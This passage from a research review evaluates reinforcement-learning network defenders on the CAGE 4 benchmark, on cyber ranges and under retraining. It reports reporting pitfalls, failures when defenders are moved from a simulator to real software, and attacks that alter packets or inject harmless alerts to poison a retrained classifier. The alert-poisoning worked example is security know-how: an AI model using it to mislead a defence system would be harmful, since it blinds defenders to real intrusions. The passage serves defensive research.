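The other definition uses what the defender could observe, and counts a Restore as correct if an alert had named the machine since its last clean-up. By this definition, 71.6% of the same Restores were correct. But the alert might have been false, or the attacker might have scanned the machine without getting in, and the machine stays flagged until somebody cleans it. In runs against the standard attacker where a supervisor assisted KEEP, 38% of machines were flagged at a typical step. The attacker was on 28.5% of the flagged machines, compared with 20.8% of all the machines KEEP protects, so an old alert is only slight evidence of an intruder.

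The difference between the definitions roughly measures how often alerts misled KEEP. If 71.6% of its Restores followed an alert and only 45.6% hit an intruder, then at least 26%, or about 20 per episode, followed an alert but hit no intruder. The true number could be lower, because the team's reconstruction of past alerts may have counted some of KEEP's own actions as evidence.

In total, KEEP reset about 42 clean machines per episode. The penalty for those Restores makes up roughly 22% of its loss, not counting the work that users lost. The published score does not separate points lost to needless Restores from points lost to successful attacks.

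False alerts did not cause all of these 42 Restores. Some probably followed genuine alerts about failed attacks, or came after the attacker had lost the machine. To separate the causes, a researcher could log which party triggered each alert, or rerun the defender with the users' false-alert rate set to zero. The audit does neither, so the share of KEEP's loss that comes from false alerts is still unknown.

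### A more accurate rule with a worse score

High precision does not guarantee a good score either. The team tested a rule with full knowledge of which machines the attacker held. It ordered a Restore whenever one of an agent's machines was compromised. Otherwise, KEEP chose the agent's action. In these runs, 65.2% of all Restores were correct, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone, but the score was −520, 333 points worse than KEEP's.

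The rule had sent about 402 orders per episode, of which only 74 ran. The rest went to busy agents, and each lowered the score by one point. When the rule held its orders until the agents were free, every action on the network was the same in all 100 episodes, but the score rose to −193. That is 5.5 points behind KEEP, a difference small enough to be chance. A reader who knew only the original result might have concluded that resetting the right machines harms the network.

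In the corrected comparison, the rule carried out about 114 Restores per episode, about 74 of them correct and 40 incorrect. KEEP carried out 77, about 35 correct and 42 incorrect. The rule therefore removed an intruder about twice as often with about the same number of mistakes, but its score was no better. Its extra Restores lost 37 points in penalties and gained 31 elsewhere. Against the standard attacker, removing an intruder saves so few points that the score hardly distinguishes an accurate defender from a much less accurate one.

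The team's first analysis was wrong because its log recorded the true state after each step had run. By then, a successful Restore had already removed the attacker, so every successful Restore counted as a mistake and KEEP's precision came out at a fraction of a percent.

Precision comparisons between papers are hard to trust. The paper on ACDZero, a 2026 defender that plans by searching ahead, reports 71% precision for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP without defining a correct clean-up. KEEP scores 45.6% or 71.6% depending on the definition, so the ten-point lead can't be interpreted. H-MARL's developers define a correct clean-up and report 73%, but that figure combines Restores with Removes, a lighter action that only stops malicious processes. KEEP scores 33.3% on a similar combined measure, but nobody has run both defenders through the same scoring code.

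Counting what happened on the network can also change which defender looks better. In MiniCAGE, the best sparse reward that Bates and colleagues tested protected the key server slightly less well than the standard reward. But with the sparse reward, the attacker gained privileged access to machines in the server's part of the network 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 with the standard reward. In the neighbouring office network, the figures were 1.31 and 21.80. An organisation that cares mainly about stolen data might well prefer the defender trained with the sparse reward, but one that cares only about keeping that server running might not.

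### How common these problems are

Rice and colleagues read the CAGE 4 leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL. They looked for the exact weights used, the random seeds and spread of results, the scoring criterion and scenario, and the attacker. None of the five comparisons included all of these.

HC-MARL, a defender with several layers of control, was tested with seven agents instead of the standard scenario's five. Its paper compares its scores of −132 and −146 with −182 for H-MARL Meta, but the stronger H-MARL Expert scores −130. In one set of trials, the HC-MARL design that scored −146 used Restore about 230 times per episode. At one point per Restore, the penalties alone would exceed 146 points, so either the reported score leaves them out or the scored runs used Restore far less often.

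The wider field has similar problems. McFadden and colleagues chose 66 papers from 1,603, keeping relevant work that was well cited or appeared in leading venues. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and discussed disagreements, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was unclear. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall.

| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Share of papers |
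|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Training settings not fully reported | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Variation between training runs not examined | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Learning task not fully specified | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| Changing conditions not handled | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Gains may come from the set-up, not the learning | 15 | 18 | 50% |
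| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 | 29% |

The average paper had 5.8 of the 11, and every paper had at least two. These figures include partial cases, and the average falls to about three if only clear cases count. The review covers more than network defence. It includes 15 papers on intrusion detection and 7 on automated defence. It excludes systems with several learning agents, which rules out most work on CAGE 4.

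The reviewers judged each paper separately, so they could spot a missing analysis of variance more easily than a fault in a simulator that many papers share. The audit of CAGE 4 found the discarded orders only by reading the simulator's code and comparing the orders that agents gave with the actions that ran.

### Reading a published comparison

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose five things:

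1. The exact weights and code version, and whether the defender is the released one or a retrained copy.
2. Whether the policy acts at random or takes its most probable action, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what any "±" measures. The spread between episodes can be more than ten times the spread between repeated averages.
3. What the score counts and on which scenario. If a paper reports precision, it should define a correct action.
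4. Which attacker the defender faced.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out, with both numbers for Restore.

These items make two scores comparable, but a fully disclosed score can still say little about false alerts or robustness. A reader should also look for the following:

- **Several training runs.** McFadden and colleagues recommend at least 5, and 20 or more for strong claims.
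- **Simple opponents for the learned policy.** These should include random actions and a hand-written rule that has the same information and the same actions. Otherwise, a good result may come from the options that the designers gave the defender.
- **A random order of moves.** Bates and colleagues found that defenders trained with their best reward in Yawning Titan left 0.9 machines compromised on average when the attacker always moved first, and 4.5 when the order varied. With the standard dense reward, the figure rose from 5.7 to 13.2.
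- **Restores of clean machines.** A comparison should give the number per episode and the work that users lost as a result, both with the users' false alerts and with them switched off. If it gives only the total score, a defender that ignores false alerts and one that merely resets fewer machines can look the same.

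## Moving a defender to a live network and retraining it

A careful benchmark comparison can show which defender does better in the simulator. On a live network, that defender would receive alerts triggered by real users, whose behavior the simulator only approximated, and it could not keep learning by trial and error because its mistakes would harm those users. Rice and colleagues know of no learned response defender in production, so the evidence comes from test networks that researchers built with real software.

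Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, explained why even training on a realistic copy of a network looked impractical at the time. Another team had needed 20 to 30 minutes per episode on a small virtual network. At 20 minutes each, a million episodes on one copy would take 38 years. Wolk and colleagues therefore trained defenders in the simulator of the second CAGE Challenge, where their best entry took second place, then tested them under different conditions. Every defender did worse on networks it had not trained on. The defenders also did worse overall against an unfamiliar attacker, although it was less efficient than the attackers in training.

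### What a simulator has to include

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulator and network into two parts. The first is how far the simulated machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. The second comes from how the designer turns a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, and it would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly.

The specialists at Hicks and colleagues' workshop objected to "magic" observations, such as a reading that shows whether a machine is compromised, because no monitoring tool can supply that fact. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from what real tools log, with realistic noise and delays. Defensive actions should take varying amounts of time and overlap with the attacker's moves, and the simulator should stop the defender from choosing impossible actions. Designers should also check the simulator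 against real software. This advice comes from experience, and the workshop did not test how much each item improves transfer.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports several failures after defenders trained in a simulator were moved to 37 virtual machines. When a defender blocked a machine's traffic, it also blocked that machine's alerts, so it could no longer detect anything there. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the defender treated them as successful. Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed that ability from the simulated users, but real employees would probably switch machines back on too.

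In some rounds the attack tool malfunctioned, and the researchers at first thought it was doing poorly because the defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when a defender that did nothing also did very well.

### From a simulator to a cyber range

The same study is the most direct test of whether a learned defender transfers. The defenders trained on 2 million simulated steps and then faced two-hour attacks on the cyber range over 134 episodes. Every 30 seconds, a defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The defender lost points for machines the attacker controlled and for machines the defender itself had disabled.

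One learned defender had trained with no false alerts, and another with a 1% chance of a false alert for each possible attack step. On the cyber range, the rate was 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them, more than three times what the second defender had trained on. The table gives average scores with users present. The best possible score is zero.

| Defender | Attacker that takes a direct route | Attacker that explores |
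|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule that acts on every alert | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Learned, no noise in training | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned, 1% noise in training | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −2,875 |

Training with noise helped a great deal, but the resulting defender did better than one that never acted only against the exploring attacker. Against the direct attacker, it lost twice as many points as the inactive defender. It had scored −3,214 against the direct attacker without users, and the whole decline from that score came from its own defensive actions, while the attacker's damage barely changed.

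The scoring penalises downtime heavily, which favours doing nothing. On these averages, the direct attacker would have to do 25% more damage before the noise-trained defender was worth using on a network without users. With users, the attacker would have to do 3.4 times as much.

The human operators did far better than any program against the exploring attacker, but only two of the five faced it. The noise-trained defender's scores against this attacker also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745.

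A British defence programme has tried a similar move, from the PrimAITE simulator to a system that includes physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success after significant engineering effort.

### Translating a policy between simulators

A policy cannot run on a new network if its inputs and actions mean something different there. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) studied this problem with attacking agents that were trained in CyberWheel and moved to other simulators without further training. A hand-written translator described each machine by how far an attack on it had progressed, and turned each of the agent's choices into "advance the attack on this machine". A neural network, the encoder, then made the translated readings from CyberWheel and the new simulator statistically similar.

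In NetSecGame, which resembles CyberWheel, the agents won 13.5% of episodes with no translation, 47.4% with the translator, and 45.2% with both the translator and the encoder. Choosing moves at random won 0.2%. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more, the agents won none of 20 episodes with the translator alone and all 20 with the encoder added. The encoder therefore helped only when the simulators differed widely. It also cut the agents' success rate in CyberWheel itself from 99.1% to 60.5%.

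There is much less evidence about real software. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions that transferred agents chose with the mix chosen by an agent built for an emulated network. The mixes were closer with translation than without it (a divergence of about 0.086 instead of 0.111, where zero means identical), but two agents can choose the same actions in a different order and get different results. They left the full emulation tests to future work. Defenders may also be harder to transfer, because they have to separate attacks from the activity of users, who differ on every network.

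### Learning on the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, cite an early test in which policies trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges, succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of real software. They instead trained their defender directly on eight virtual machines with real services, real vulnerabilities and scripted users. Every five seconds the defender could isolate or reboot a machine, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy or wait.

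The method reduces the number of real episodes the defender needs by learning a world model, a neural network that predicts the next alerts and rewards. The defender collects some real episodes, updates the model with them, and then practises on the model's predictions. The model tracks the effects of the defender's actions separately from user activity, so it is less likely to attribute a burst of user activity to the defender's last action. A third component summarizes the attacker's recent behaviour.

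The team trained each version for three days and repeated this with five random seeds. One scripted attacker withdrew at any sign of a decoy, and the other continued if the target looked valuable. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without separate tracking of users | −62 | −48 |
| Without that or the attacker summary | −78 | −58 |
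| Rainbow, a standard algorithm with no world model | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer roughly halved Rainbow's losses. Of the 54 points it gained against the cautious attacker, 24 came from using a world model, 16 from the attacker summary, and 14 from tracking users separately.

Training ran on eight copies of the network at once. At about eight minutes per episode, three days allow at most 4,100 episodes, far fewer than a million. That is still 24 days of network time, with an attack in every episode and a defender that interrupts users while it learns. Training also used a log of the attacker's true moves and a reward that depended on which attacks had succeeded. A company would not have this information for a real intrusion, so it would still need a copy of its network to train on.

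Du and Kiekintveld do not claim that three days would be enough on a production network, and they did not test attackers that learn. They found that when users suddenly became busier in the middle of an episode, the world model temporarily failed to separate their activity from the effects of the defender's actions. Such changes would occur on a real network whenever a shift starts or an update goes out.

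### Retraining as users and attackers change

A defender trained on the right network can still become less effective as that network changes. McFadden and colleagues warn that even a routine firewall or software update can degrade a learned defender without any visible failure. Retraining on recent alerts would let the defender keep up, but the attacker causes some of those alerts and so could influence what the defender learns.

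An attacker may need to trigger very few harmless alerts to mislead a retrained defender. In the earlier example with 9 real alerts and 100 false ones a day, 8.3% of alerts are real, and the defender should act if the share is above 7.7%. If an attacker triggers nine more harmless alerts of the same type each day, the share falls to 9 in 118, or 7.6%. A defender retrained on those records would learn to ignore all alerts of that type, including the real ones.

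In *Adapting Under Fire* (2025), Rivas, Saika and colleagues let an attacker and a defender adapt in turn over 120 batches of recorded traffic. The attacker learned to change details of malicious packets, such as how long they may travel before they expire, so that a classifier would label them harmless. The defender learned which of four methods to use to retrain the classifier, but did not triage alerts. The table gives the range of accuracy across three attack algorithms, before and after the attacker altered its packets.

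| Dataset | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 96–98%, falling to 64–69% | 92–96%, falling to 76–78% |
| ACI IoT (home devices) | 93–98%, falling to 68–70% | 80–86%, falling to 66–68% |

Retraining helped on the first dataset, but on the second it made the classifier less accurate on unaltered traffic and no better under attack. Rivas and colleagues emphasize a gain of up to 30% from two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each, but that gain is the recovery on new data and does not mean that the next attack will fail.

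Retraining the classifier on a few random recent samples, or on the samples it was least sure about, earned slightly positive average rewards (0.15 and 0.22). Retraining it on its own confident guesses earned −4.66, probably because successful attacks are the ones it confidently labels harmless. The two better methods need correct labels, which analysts may supply only after an incident. The results include only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether retraining raised the number of false alerts.

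In a follow-up, *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained several attackers and rewarded each for evading the classifier in a different way from the others. The attackers took turns, and the defender retrained after each one. In a second experiment, each attacker had three turns in a row.

| Round | After a new attacker each round | After retraining | After the first attacker, repeated |
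|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 98% | 89% |
| 2 | 35% | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 92% | not run |

Accuracy after an attack averaged about 35%, compared with about 68% in the earlier study. Rivas and Piplai attribute this to the variety of the attackers, but a single attacker did nearly as much damage over three rounds. Repeated retraining may have made the classifier easier to fool. The paper does not report checking whether the altered packets would still carry out an attack. Accuracy also fell less on a mixture of normal, malicious and altered traffic, to between 45% and 84%. Still, the results show that a classifier's recovery from one attack is weak evidence that it will withstand the next.

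### Safeguards, in order of use

An organisation could start by giving the defender live alerts and recording what it would have done, without letting it act. This would measure needless actions well. It would show little about missed attacks, because successful attacks are rare (about one every five months at the Illinois centre), so staff would also have to stage some. For learned response defenders, this step has only been proposed. The defenders on the cyber range and in FOE-Dreamer acted from the start, and the nearest test is Ghifiardi and Rachman's replay of past alerts.

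Next, the organisation can let the defender act without approval, at first only when the action is easy to undo. The cyber range researchers removed an action that deleted user accounts because deleting the main administrator account broke the machine. Zhang and colleagues' map of permitted steps greatly reduced false positives, but they tested it only on recorded traffic. Neither limit was tested with real users.

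A person could approve each disruptive action, such as shutting down a server, but this could take up most of their time. The noise-trained defender on the cyber range acted in 6% of its decisions, or up to 14 times in two hours. At eight minutes per case, the low end of what Banstola and colleagues' analysts reported, 14 approvals would take one person nearly the whole two hours, for a network of 37 machines. The operators on the cyber range made good decisions working directly from the alerts, but nobody there tested people who approve a program's suggestions, and busy analysts may just accept the suggestions.

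If the defender fails, or the alerts stop resembling those it trained on, a simple rule can take over. On the cyber range, the rule that acted on every alert did worse than doing nothing, so waiting and calling an analyst may be a better fallback for response. For staffing, the simple threshold rule that Shah and colleagues tested coped with small batches of alerts without any training. Both studies compared rules with a learned defender, but switching from one to the other during an attack remains untested.

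Each retrained version should pass a check against old and new attackers before it replaces the current one. Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, included such a check when retraining a traffic classifier. The new version replaces the old one only if it does well enough on ordinary validation data and on altered attacks kept out of its training. Before retraining, attackers trained with reinforcement learning evaded every classifier completely, yet overall accuracy stayed high because attacks were rare in the data, so a check has to count missed attacks and false alerts separately. After retraining, detection recovered to near-perfect levels, but Ioannou and colleagues present this as a controlled test, not as proof that the system is ready for a company's traffic.

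For response defenders, Potteiger and colleagues did part of this check in a simulator by testing their retrained defender against both the new attacker and the original scripts. A fuller check would also train a fresh attacker against each candidate defender and replay several weeks of normal activity recorded before the update, including a busy week. An attacker who had fed harmless alerts into the recent data could not have changed those older weeks.
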